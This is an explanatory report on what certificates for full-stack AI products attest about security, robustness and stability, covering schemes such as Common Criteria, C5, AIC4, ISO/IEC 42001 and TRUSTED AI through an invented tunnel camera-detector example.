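# Certification of full-stack AI solutions: what certificates attest about security, robustness and stability

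## What certification is and what a full-stack AI solution consists of

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a named object meets stated requirements. The object can be a kettle, a hospital laboratory, a cloud service or a welder. A full-stack AI solution combines hardware, a software framework, a platform, a trained model and an application in one product, which a supplier sells under a single contract. However, certification bodies mostly assess the parts or the companies that make them, so a buyer can have many certificates and still not know how the trained model will behave.

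Governments now promote such products. The US Department of Commerce officially defined a "full-stack AI technology package" in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which invited groups of companies to offer complete packages to foreign buyers. The department had received 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the department picked the first 33 in November. The Salesforce package runs on the company's own cloud, uses Informatica for data governance, and includes AI agents that use both Salesforce's models and other firms'.

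A place on that list is not a certificate. The department decides on listings according to the national interest, weighing programme rules, policy goals, national security and cybersecurity. Its criteria do not include a test of how well the model works.

### From standard to certificate

Certification has a fairly strict vocabulary that is older than the present AI industry. Its reference work, *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is any need or expectation that somebody has stated, so an assessor can check an object only against stated needs or expectations.

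A standards organisation usually sets the requirements in a standard. A scheme owner, which may be a government, a trade association or a certification body, then draws up a scheme with rules for which objects qualify, which requirements they must meet and how assessors check them. Under the European Commission's *EU cybersecurity certification framework*, for instance, each scheme should also specify its intended level of assurance (basic, substantial or high), in proportion to the risk of the product's intended use. Assessors test, inspect or audit the object. The certification body then reviews the results and issues a certificate if it decides they demonstrate conformity.

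Every certificate has a scope, and nothing outside that scope has been assessed. After issuing a certificate, the certification body may repeat some of its checks, a process called surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the certified object stops meeting the requirements. According to the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a certificate is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience in a testing laboratory to show how little a certificate can cover under Common Criteria, the main international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. It may cover only one version in one configuration, examined against one list of requirements, and so exclude the next software version.

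ISO does not issue certificates, although people often call products "ISO-certified." ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that an applicant has to find an external certification body.

Because a certifier may itself be incompetent or partial, an accreditation body, such as Germany's DAkkS, can assess it and confirm its competence, impartiality and consistent operation for specific activities. Product certifiers work to ISO's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services* (2012), while iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes separate criteria for those who certify AI management systems. Accreditation for one kind of work does not carry over to the other. Accreditation is also voluntary in most countries, as *What is certification?* (2021) from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) points out, so a genuine certificate can come from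 an unaccredited body. The IAF no longer exists. According to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) page *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, the organisation of that name took over the roles of the IAF and its sister body for laboratories on 1 January 2026.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) traces the chain from AI law to certification. For robustness, the chain would run roughly as follows. A law requires certain systems to be robust. A standard such as IEEE 3129-2023, for image-recognition services, sets out a test procedure. Testers measure robustness with a tool such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library with more than eighty attack and defence methods, and a certifier judges the results. Certification tends to be the step that is lacking. When Agarwal and Nene looked closely at fairness, they found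 many free tools and metrics but very few independent programmes that certify AI systems as fair.

### Declaration, audit and certification

The same test results can lead to different documents, depending on who assesses the product. If the provider assesses its own product and states that it conforms, the result is a declaration. This is true even if the provider hires a consultant, because ISO/IEC class the work of an outside firm under the provider's control as the provider's own. A customer may instead audit its supplier. Customers have good reason to be thorough, but they check what matters to them, and another buyer may need something else. The term "certification" is reserved for assessments by parties that are independent of the provider and have no interest as users.

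The AI field uses the word "certification" more loosely. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) applies the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a German guide to structured evaluation, to a system that recognises emotions in faces. The paper concedes that this does not replace the conformity assessment that EU law requires. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this self-certification is a declaration. It may still be good evidence, since nobody has better access to a system than its provider, but the buyer is relying on the provider's word.

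### The five layers, and an invented tunnel

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A road authority wants to buy a camera system that detects people and stopped vehicles in a road tunnel and alerts the control room.

| Layer | What it does | In the invented tunnel system |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Carry out the calculations | Servers with GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once |
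| Software framework | Turns a trained model into instructions for the chips | An inference framework, which passes each camera image through the model |
| Cloud platform | Hosts the software, stores data, controls access, distributes updates | A hosted platform run by the supplier |
| Trained model | Computes an output from an input, in a way it learned from data | An image-detection model that marks people and stopped vehicles |
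| Application | Puts the output to use | The operators' alarm screen, with a language-model assistant that answers questions about emergency procedures |

The detection model is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The language model behind the assistant is also a learned component, but a buyer could easily miss it because it is inside the application layer.

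The International Trade Administration also counts five layers, but different ones. It groups cloud services with hardware and treats data pipelines and security as separate layers. That suits a trade programme, which has to work out which countries' companies supply what. For assessing behaviour, it makes more sense to treat security as a property every layer needs, and training data as part of how the model was made.

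The road authority has one question for the supplier. Will the system keep detecting incidents in smoke, after an update and under attack?

### What a certificate can be about

Suppose the supplier answers with a pile of certificates. The authority first has to find out what kind of object each one concerns.

Some certificates concern a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation runs some part of its affairs. ISO 9001 is the standard for quality management systems, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI management systems. An auditor checks that the organisation has and follows such a system. In a joint note on ISO 9001, IAF and ISO stress that the standard sets requirements for the management system, not for the products. The invented supplier could hold such a certificate even if no auditor had watched the detector work in smoke.

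A development process is narrower, consisting of the prescribed steps by which a team specifies, builds, tests and releases one kind of product. A certificate for it is evidence that the team takes care in that work. A product certificate covers an identified version of the product itself. Of these certificates, only this one can be direct evidence of how the detector performs, and only if the scheme's requirements include performance. Certifiers also examine people, as TÜV SÜD does for specialists in AI quality, but an engineer's qualification is not evidence about a particular product.

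There is no agreement on how much a management-system certificate should count towards a product certificate. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early working draft of a guide for designers of AI schemes, suggested "joint certification" and recorded the drafters' disagreements about it. Supporters thought that certifying both the AI system and the organisation behind it would give the strongest ground for trust. Others replied that many product schemes already include management requirements, so a new label would only confuse the market. A third group pointed out that under a management system the organisation sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, and that both may fall short of what outsiders would accept.

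The third group has a good case against accepting a management-system certificate in place of a product test, but a weaker one against requiring both. A product test shows how the present version behaves, while the management system can affect whether the next version gets the same care. The guide, the future ISO/IEC 42007, is unfinished. DIN's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026) lists a draft from August 2026, and DAkkS expects publication in late 2027.

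### Robustness, stability, adaptability and security

The 2024 ISO/IEC draft lists 25 properties that a scheme might assess, with robustness and security as separate entries. Stability and adaptability do not appear under those names, and the closest entries are predictability, reliability and maintainability. The drafters expected a scheme to pick only a few properties, and they doubted that the guide would keep any property that nobody could state as a measurable requirement. A buyer who hears that a system "is certified" therefore needs to know which properties the certificate covers.

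Robustness means that performance stays within stated limits when inputs or conditions vary, whether by chance or because of an attack. The hypothetical detector is not robust if it finds nearly everyone in clear air but misses a person on foot in thin smoke.

Stability means consistent results for equivalent inputs, across repeated runs and over time. If an operator asks the assistant twice whether to close the tunnel for the same stopped lorry and gets a yes and then a no, the system is unstable.

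Adaptability is the ability to be retrained, or to go on learning, while still meeting the requirements. If a detector learns to recognise electric scooters through retraining but then misses people lying on the road, whom it used to detect, it fails on adaptability.

Security means that unauthorized people cannot read, alter or disable the system or its data. For example, it fails when someone uses a stolen maintenance password to freeze the picture from one camera while traffic builds up behind a crash.

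A system can easily have one of these properties and lack another. A detector that misses every person in smoke on every run is stable but not robust. A model that nobody can retrain without breaking it may be robust and stable for years but become useless once the authority switches to infrared cameras. A secure platform can encrypt a fragile model and deliver it to the tunnel. A detector that copes with smoke and headlight glare is little use if the platform still has its factory password.

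Robustness and security overlap in one place. Someone who wears a printed pattern that makes the detector overlook them has successfully attacked the system without breaking into it. An assessor who checks only passwords, encryption and software patches will not find that weakness.

### Two meanings of "certificate"

In machine-learning research, a "robustness certificate" is a mathematical guarantee about one model and one input, not a document issued by a certification body. For a model *f*, an image *x* and a distance *r*, it is a proof that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ within distance *r* of *x*. The distance can be measured, for example, by how much the brightness of the pixels changes.

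Within the range it covers, such a proof gives a stronger guarantee than laboratory testing can, because it holds for every image in that range, including those nobody tested. But the proof concerns only one image and those close to it, since *r* is usually small, whereas smoke changes many pixels by a lot. It also does not show that *f*(*x*) was correct. If a model overlooks a pedestrian in the original image, a valid proof can show that it will also overlook the pedestrian in every image within the range. A certification body could accept such proofs as part of its evidence. A supplier who advertises a "certified robust" model may have proofs but no certificate from such a body, or a certificate but no proofs, and the authority in the invented example would need to ask which.

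### Why learned components fit badly

Much of the invented tunnel system is ordinary hardware and software, which assessors know how to deal with. The detector is harder, and aviation shows why most clearly because its rules for software are so exacting. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires each requirement to be traceable to the code that implements it, and the code to be traceable back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes how this tracing fails for a neural network. The network's behaviour comes from the training process and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the requirements document specifies neither. An assessor can read every weight in the detector without finding one that implements "detect a person lying down". The paper quotes an earlier aviation report, CoDANN II, which describes the link between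 requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also argues that neural networks break the assumption that the same input gives the same output, but this is too strong for many networks. A detector with fixed weights, run on the same hardware with the same settings, will normally give the same answer to the same image. A language-model assistant often will not, because such models commonly choose their words partly at random. The more serious problem is that an assessor cannot tell from a correct answer on one image what the model will do with a slightly different one, and there is no written rule from which to work it out.

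Engineers also cannot simply write the missing specification, because if they could define in terms of pixels what a person in a tunnel looks like, they would not have needed to train a model. But part of the gap is due to neglect. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) observes that model developers often never see the requirements of the larger system, because organisations do not treat the model as a software component. Even without a complete specification, the road authority can specify how often the detector may miss a person at a given density of smoke, and make sure that the people who train the model know the figure.

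Certifiers have long assessed objects that contain no code to trace. A laboratory judges a fire door by burning a sample, and it could judge a detector by showing it images. Laboratories agree on a standard curve of temperature over time to represent a building fire, but they have no agreed set of images to represent everything a tunnel camera may encounter.

The scenes the camera records will also change. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a study of defence purchasing, concludes that machine learning is closer to a continuing service than to a finished product, because a model's behaviour depends on data that keep shifting. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) finds DO-178C too rigid for the same reason, and proposes continuous checks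 on performance and data quality. Both papers concern models that take in new data over time, but a frozen model has the same problem. If the invented authority replaces its yellow tunnel lamps with white ones, the detector will be working on images unlike those in its test, and its miss rate may be quite different, even though the supplier has altered nothing and the version number on the certificate still matches.

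## Certificates for the hardware, the cloud platform and the organisation

The servers are the easiest part of the invented tunnel system to certify. Suppose each one contains a security chip that stores encryption keys and prevents the machine from starting if someone has tampered with the machine's basic software. Engineers designed and documented this behaviour, so a laboratory can check the chip against their description, usually under a set of rules called the Common Criteria.

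### Common Criteria, from claim to certificate

In the Common Criteria, the Target of Evaluation is the object under examination. It can be a whole product or part of one, and here it would be the chip without the server around it. The developer writes a Security Target, which explains what the product protects and how. It normally starts with the threats, then sets out the security objectives that address them and the functions that meet those objectives. For example, one threat is that a technician in the server room might try to copy the keys. The objective is then that the keys never leave the chip, so the chip does its encryption internally and has no command for reading a key out.

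A Protection Profile sets out such requirements for a type of product, like firewalls or smart cards, so buyers can compare rival products. Researchers have also proposed one for AI systems. Without a profile, the developer decides what to claim and can leave out an inconvenient threat.

The laboratory examines the Security Target first, because it cannot test unclear claims. It then studies the product's design documents and user instructions, checks how the developer controls versions and deliveries, tests the security functions and looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A certification body reviews the findings and issues the certificate.

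The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, determines how thoroughly the laboratory examines the product. At EAL1 in Common Criteria (2022), the evaluators test the product as customers receive it against its specification and search public sources for known weaknesses. They can do this without the developer's help, and the evaluation provides evidence that the product works as its documentation describes. From EAL4, the developer must also provide source code or hardware designs, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design.

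The level describes how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims, however modest they were, though people often misread it as a grade for security. A chip with two security functions at EAL5 may protect less than one with twenty at EAL2. A higher level also doesn't always mean testing against harder attacks, because the required vulnerability analysis is the same at EAL2 and EAL3, and at EAL6 and EAL7.

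The framework is about protecting assets from unauthorised disclosure, modification and loss of use. It can be applied to other areas of IT, but its introduction contains no claim that it suits them. According to the introduction, unsuitable methods or irrelevant properties can make the results meaningless. For the tunnel, the asset might be the file that holds the detector's weights, regardless of how well the detector works.

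CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021), a procedure from the framework's development board, treats a certificate as technically valid only at the moment of issue, because nobody can predict new methods of attack. The usual five-year validity period is administrative and determines how long the product stays on the official list. The certificate then moves to an archive, unless a re-assessment against current attacks extends it for another five years. Zorz (2026) gives buyers a similar warning in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*.

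Buyers should also check the edition. Common Criteria's *Publications* lists CC:2022 as the latest release, but the board's member countries will accept Security Targets based on profiles from the older version 3.1 until the end of 2027. The same text is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. ISO (2026) published new editions of the part on assurance levels in April and the part on the individual checks in May.

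### The European scheme and FIPS 140

Since February 2025 suppliers have been able to apply for a certificate under the EUCC, the EU's voluntary scheme based on the Common Criteria. *EUCC Certification Scheme*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes two levels of assurance, "substantial" and "high". All member states recognise the certificate. H3C (2026), a maker of network equipment, announced one at the substantial level in July for a family of wireless controllers and access points, the kind of equipment that might carry a tunnel's camera images.

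The European Commission lists firewalls, routers, operating systems, databases and biometric systems among the products the scheme covers. Biometric systems often use machine learning, so the scheme does not exclude AI, but it certifies only the products' cybersecurity.

Common Criteria evaluators do not judge the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms. Government buyers in the United States and Canada rely on FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages keys. A laboratory tests the module, and the two governments' joint Cryptographic Module Validation Program issues the certificate. The current version, FIPS 140-3, follows the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and has four security levels, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. At the higher levels, testers may also try non-invasive attacks, such as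 working out a key from the chip's power consumption.

On 21 September 2026 the programme moved every remaining certificate for the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to its Historical List, as Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* reports. The move did not make the modules weaker, but vendors can no longer use those certificates to support new federal purchases (Gervis, 2025, *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*). A FIPS 140-3 certificate lasts five years.

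Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* advises buyers to match the certificate to the exact software or firmware version in use, not just the product family. Even then, validated encryption only keeps the camera images, including any smoke they show, from being read or altered on their way to the detector.

### The cloud platform

The supplier will probably first offer a certificate for its platform to ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information-security management (current edition 2022). Auditors check how a company identifies risks to its information, whom it makes responsible and whether it operates the safeguards it has chosen. ONEKEY, a German firm that assesses the cybersecurity of manufacturers' devices, announced such a certificate in 2026. It covers how the firm handles information, not its product.

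Germany's C5 catalogue is more specific to cloud services. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) first published it in 2016, according to BSI's *Cloud computing C5 criteria catalogue*. Independent auditors report on whether a provider meets the criteria, and the resulting attestation comes in two types. Cyber Compliance Watch explains that Type 1 applies to a specific date and Type 2 to a sustained period. Type 2 is more useful to the road authority because a supplier can prepare for a single date. German law has required Type 2 for cloud services in healthcare since July 2025, according to the audit firm Rödl & Partner (2025).

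A new edition, C5:2026, came out in April. KPMG counts 168 criteria, up from 121 in the 2020 edition, and 14 controls on managing encryption keys, up from two. The auditor's report must now detail how the provider met each requirement, dealt with deviations and involved subcontractors. That report will be more useful to the road authority than just knowing that the provider has an attestation.

Sources disagree slightly about when the new edition becomes compulsory. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* says it applies to audit engagements that start on or after 1 June 2027, while KPMG refers to assessment periods from that date. Providers may switch earlier, so for now a valid attestation can rest on either edition. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports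 that it is still mainly established companies that can afford C5, so a small supplier may lack an attestation only because of the cost.

In 2021 BSI published the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* as a companion to C5, which does not deal with machine learning as such. Its criteria cover security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias, from development through to operation. BSI had methods such as deep neural networks in mind, with image classification as a typical use, so the tunnel detector would fit well.

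BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4) addresses the authority's question more directly than any other document in this part of the stack. It requires providers to analyse the consequences of a lack of robustness, take measures against it, and include AI-specific attacks in their risk management. Customers should then be able to learn from the audit report what form of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and what its limits are.

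But the catalogue sets no pass mark for smoke, and BSI considers it an open question how far anyone can audit robustness. It warns that a service with a report is not necessarily robust enough for a given use. Customers have to judge that themselves, and they bear the remaining risk. BSI does not select the auditors or read their reports.

BSI states that no certification procedure exists for AIC4 either, although KPMG offers to help providers obtain "AIC4 certification". KPMG also requires a valid C5 attestation before the audit, whereas BSI would in principle allow a comparable catalogue instead. BSI has decided not to update the 2021 text while international work on test criteria continues. Because there is no certificate, the authority should ask for the audit report and read the pages on robustness. If those pages describe only how often the supplier reviews its risks, the authority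 will learn little about the detector from them.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a newer set of AI controls, for which it released *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) in June. The guidelines make the cloud provider responsible for security, privacy and compliance risks in its cloud services. An auditor could check the tunnel platform for all of these risks and find no problems without measuring how well a model hosted there detects people.

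### ISO/IEC 42001 and the organisation

Suppliers increasingly present ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certificates as proof that their AI is trustworthy. The standard's requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The examples below are invented.

| Clause | Subject | What an auditor might look for at the tunnel supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | A statement of which products and departments the management system covers |
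| 5 | Leadership | An AI policy that top management has approved, with named people in charge |
| 6 | Planning | An assessment of what could go wrong if the detector misses someone, and a plan for reducing the risk |
| 7 | Support | Proof that the people who retrain the detector are competent to do so |
| 8 | Operation | Records that the team followed the plan for the latest release |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitoring results, internal audits and minutes of management reviews |
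| 10 | Improvement | A record of a past failure, its cause and the correction |

Annex A adds a reference set of controls covering areas such as the data used for AI systems, their life cycle and supplier relations. The organisation compares its own measures with this set and explains in a Statement of Applicability which controls it applies and which it leaves out. Two certified companies can therefore have rather different controls.

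Certification follows the usual course for management systems, as does certification to ISO/IEC 27001. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents and decide whether the organisation is ready for a full audit. In stage 2 they interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the documents. The certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a full recertification audit before it expires. Each surveillance audit covers only part of the management system, so if the supplier sells ten AI products, the sample may not include the tunnel detector in any given year.

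Even if it does, the auditors work from the supplier's own criteria. The Annex A control on verification and validation requires the organisation to define how it will test an AI system and by what criteria, but does not set those criteria. Suppose the supplier decides that missing one person in ten in thin smoke is acceptable, documents its reasons, tests the detector and records a miss rate of nine per cent. An auditor could find that the testing process conforms, and the road authority could still have good reason to reject the system.

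*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) makes the same distinction between a conforming management system and a safe product, and adds that the standard is organised by management function rather than by the parts of a system. A finding against clause 9 shows that monitoring is deficient, but not whether the fault is in the cameras, the detector or the operators' screen.

The certificate is still some evidence of how carefully the supplier will treat the next version. However, a different standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management that the EU's AI Act requires of providers.

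### Adding a diagnosis to the audit finding

Surve and colleagues propose a way to get more technical information out of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Their method is for cyber-physical systems, such as robots and driverless cars, in which software influences physical processes. They break clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 questions. For each question, an assessor notes the evidence and judges how far the organisation meets the requirement. Software then applies fixed rules to those judgements.

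Stage A gives the ordinary audit result. It uses 26 rules to classify each answer as a conformity, an opportunity for improvement, a minor nonconformity, a major nonconformity or "not assessed". For example, if the tunnel supplier does not track missed detections after installation, it fails a requirement, and the rules raise this to a major nonconformity because safety depends on the tracking.

Stage B leaves that result alone and adds four things to it:

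- **The location of the weakness.** The assessor assigns it to governance or to one of seven layers, which run from physical movement through sensing and decision-making to human supervision. The tunnel finding would go under sensing and perception.
- **The maturity of the practice.** The assessor scores traceability, consistent use, monitoring, improvement and coordination across layers from 0 to 4. From the scores the software derives one of five levels, from "Initial" to "Optimized", and identifies what holds the practice back from the next level.
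- **A target level.** Practices with a greater impact on safety or security have to reach a higher one.
- **An action.** For the tunnel supplier it might be a test of the detector on recent footage, followed by regular checks.

The researchers tried this on Meridian Robotics, a company they invented, with its own policies and records. Of the 159 answers, 143 (89.9%) conformed. But only 49 of those 143, about a third, reached the category "High assurance", which required an average of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination. With other thresholds and ways of averaging, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

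These percentages don't measure how real certified companies perform, because the researchers wrote the evidence, scored it and set the thresholds. It is more informative that 127 of the 159 answers concerned governance and only 32 concerned the layers of the robots themselves. Meridian had a well-tested emergency stop, but nobody monitored how its AI models performed in service, and the company had left the network that carried stop commands outside the scope of its management system. A buyer who saw only a certificate and the rate of conforming answers would miss both faults, and would have to read the scope to find the second.

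The method uses the same records as the audit to identify what should be tested, but Surve and colleagues state that it does no testing itself. The software always gives the same output for the same scores, but the researchers have not shown that two assessors would give the same scores. One analyst also wrote all 159 questions. For now, the method is best treated as a systematic way to decide what to investigate next.

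### The Cruise robotaxi

Surve and colleagues also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, but then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. Remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre finished. Investigators later also found deficiencies in how the company communicated about and reported the accident.

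From the public record the researchers could answer 51 of the 159 questions. Fifty of the answers were nonconformities and one was a conformity. The findings clustered in four places:

- **Perception:** the taxi did not keep an adequate representation of where the pedestrian was.
- **Decision-making:** it pulled over when it should have stayed still.
- **Human supervision:** it was doubtful whether remote staff had the time, the authority and the technical means to stop it.
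- **Governance:** there were weaknesses in disclosure, escalation and management review.

The added diagnosis helps distinguish two findings that an ordinary audit would have ranked equally because both were major nonconformities. One concerned the company's communication, which needs rules on disclosure and a check for omissions. The other concerned the taxi's behaviour after a collision, which requires engineers to validate the control logic and make the car stay still. The injury happened at the layer of physical movement, but the researchers placed hardly any of the blame there.

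The case is a weak test of the method. The researchers knew what had gone wrong, and they scored the company from accident reports, which focus on failures and rarely mention what worked. Fifty nonconformities out of 51 is about what one would expect from such material. They also did not claim that Cruise conformed to ISO/IEC 42001, so the accident cannot show whether a certified operator would have done better. The 108 unanswered questions may matter more to a buyer, because they show that outsiders could not assess two thirds of what a management audit covers, even after a heavily investigated accident. A road authority will know far less about its supplier unless the contract gives it access to the audit report.

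### What the tunnel supplier's documents support

The table assumes that the invented supplier holds a full set of the documents described above, all of them current.

| Layer | Certificate or report | Sentence it supports | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Common Criteria or EUCC certificate for the security chip | A laboratory found that this version of the chip protects keys as its Security Target describes. | Does the detector whose weights the chip protects work? |
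| Software framework | FIPS 140-3 certificate for the encryption module it uses | This exact version of the module passed the tests for its security level. | Does the detector still find the same people after an update to the framework? |
| Cloud platform | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and C5 Type 2 attestation | The supplier manages information security, and its cloud controls worked over the period audited. | What does the detector do when someone wears a pattern designed to fool it? |
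| Trained model | AIC4 audit report, which is not a certificate | An auditor examined how the supplier analyses and improves the robustness of its AI service. | How often does the detector miss a person in smoke, and is that acceptable in this tunnel? |
| Application | None | None | Do operators get the alarm in time, and does the assistant give consistent answers? |
| Organisation behind all layers | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The supplier has an AI management system that meets the standard, within the stated scope. | Are the limits that the supplier set for its own detector strict enough? |

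## Certificates for the AI system itself

The hypothetical tunnel supplier can hold every certificate described so far, and the road authority still won't know how often the detector misses a person in smoke. Finding out requires examining the trained model. A few organisations have drawn up schemes for this, and one of the best documented is TRUSTED AI, from the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA.

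### TRUSTED AI and its scope

TÜV AUSTRIA began work on the scheme in 2019 with the machine-learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version. Its roughly 200 requirements covered secure software development, how the model works, and ethics and data protection. It applied only to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers. The tunnel detector would have met that condition, since people mark the pedestrians in its training images.

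The white paper sorts applications into four criticality levels by the worst harm a failure could cause. At level 1 nobody can get hurt, at level 2 the harm is limited and temporary, at level 3 someone could die, and at level 4 many people could die. A detector that overlooks somebody lying in the road belongs at level 3 or above, so it would have been too risky to certify under the 2021 catalogue, which only went up to level 2.

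The scheme has grown since then. In 2023 its backers founded a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI. According to the venture's press release of December 2026, pressetext's *Geprüfte KI-Sicherheit statt Black Box*, the scheme has 56 test categories and covers generative models. The number of categories doesn't show growth, because the sections listed in the 2021 white paper also add up to 56. The road authority would have to ask whether the scheme now accepts applications in which someone could die, and what it requires of a language-model assistant.

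*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) described TRUSTED AI as the only commercial certificate at that time to cover the quality of the finished product as well as its development. That claim comes from people associated with the scheme, but TRUSTED AI does differ from a management-system certificate. The applicant has to define the operating domain, set a minimum performance, and show by a statistical test on independently drawn samples that the model reaches it.

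The scheme's own developers and auditors acknowledge that it has no accreditation and does not replace the assessment that EU law requires. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) defines "certification" as a statement that a system meets the requirements in its catalogue. Schweighofer and colleagues cover only the basics of software security and expect systems with relevant risks to have a separate certificate, for example to ISO/IEC 27001. So the tunnel supplier would need this certificate on top of the ones it already has.

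### How an audit runs

Winter and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. The applicant receives a catalogue of requirements, and its developers check for themselves what is missing.
2. Auditors and developers meet to fix the scope.
3. The auditors read the specifications, process descriptions and rules on who is responsible for what.
4. They interview the people in charge of each process.
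5. They carry out a technical inspection, which covers test reports, measurement results and monitoring records.
6. They write a report and divide the negative findings into substantial and non-substantial nonconformities.

In a September press release, *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), TRUSTIFAI still lists gap analysis, technical inspection and certification by TÜV AUSTRIA as stages of the process.

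Under the 2021 rules, the certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year and after major changes. The provider must not alter the certified model. If the hypothetical supplier retrains its detector to recognise electric scooters, it must have the detector recertified, though this process is usually shorter.

The developers run most of the tests themselves. They must set aside a test set that they did not use during development. From level 2, they must also try the model on entirely new data under safe, realistic conditions. An independent party has to supervise that field test only from level 3. The auditors judge whether the tests were sound, but Winter and colleagues concede that real datasets are often too large to easily spot a faulty division into training and test data, so auditors assessed that point qualitatively.

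Still, these auditors' catalogue includes a check on whether the minimum performance is reasonable for the task, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not cover. A supplier that considers it acceptable to miss one person in ten would have to justify that figure to someone who knows the subject.

A buyer cannot easily tell how strict these certificates are. TÜV AUSTRIA provides its requirements on request but keeps the auditors' notes confidential. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) publicly lists the requirements for that company's own mark. These requirements follow ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, and the first ones cover whether the product is an AI system and whether the law forbids its use. Because the two companies run different schemes, "TÜV" on a certificate does not identify the scheme.

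### Mistakes the auditors met

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes they have seen in their audits, many of which make a model look better in testing than it will be in use.

The clearest case is data leakage, where information about the test data reaches the model during training. The auditors found images from one video sequence in both the training and the test data. In the tunnel, a camera might film the same broken-down lorry for ten minutes. If the supplier split those frames at random, the detector would be tested on near copies of its training images. Other developers had rescaled their data or trimmed extreme values before splitting it, so the test data had already influenced the training data.

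Leakage can make test results look almost perfect. Winter and colleagues cite a group of papers in which researchers predicted premature births almost perfectly from a public dataset. The researchers had duplicated the rare cases before splitting the data, so copies of the same cases appeared in both the training and test sets. In a competition to recognise marine animals by their sounds, one team reached almost 100% accuracy from the length, time stamps and order of the audio files alone.

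Another finding is that some domains were vaguely defined. One system was meant for the whole of Europe but was trained and tested only on data from the German-speaking countries. Other domain definitions left out technical details of the recording set-up. Some developers had simulated certain operating conditions with image filters, so neither training nor testing included the real ones. The tunnel supplier would be strongly tempted to do the same, because adding grey haze to clear images is much cheaper than filling a tunnel with smoke. But a detector that works on these images may still fail in real smoke, which billows, glows in headlights and can hide a person's legs.

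The auditors also met providers who failed to detect drift. Drift can change the images, as when the authority replaces its yellow lamps, or it can change the right response to the same images, as when the authority starts to allow maintenance vans to stop in a lay-by. A check on image brightness might catch the first kind but would miss the second. Some providers also kept no log of how often their system switched to its fallback, so they missed an easy sign of trouble.

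Measures can also be badly chosen. In an example from Winter and colleagues, an illness affects 100 of 10,000 patients, so a model that declares everybody healthy is 99% accurate but useless. A high accuracy figure for the tunnel detector could be just as uninformative, because most tunnel images contain no pedestrians. Schweighofer and colleagues also describe test sets that were too small to support any confident conclusion, and developers who saw systematic failures in unusual cases but ignored them because the overall score seemed good enough.

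The list doesn't show how common each mistake is. However, companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than most, so the rest of the market is unlikely to do better.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS has published its criteria in full. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a translation of a catalogue published in German in 2021. It is meant for assessors and developers, and no certificate comes with it.

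Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog* presents a way to define criteria for a specific application. The assessor first describes the application and its life cycle, then rates how much harm could arise in each of six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension that matters, the applicant sets objectives, derives criteria from them and documents the measures taken. Someone would still have to decide what miss rate is acceptable in the tunnel. Finally, the assessor weighs conflicts between dimensions and reaches an overall judgement.

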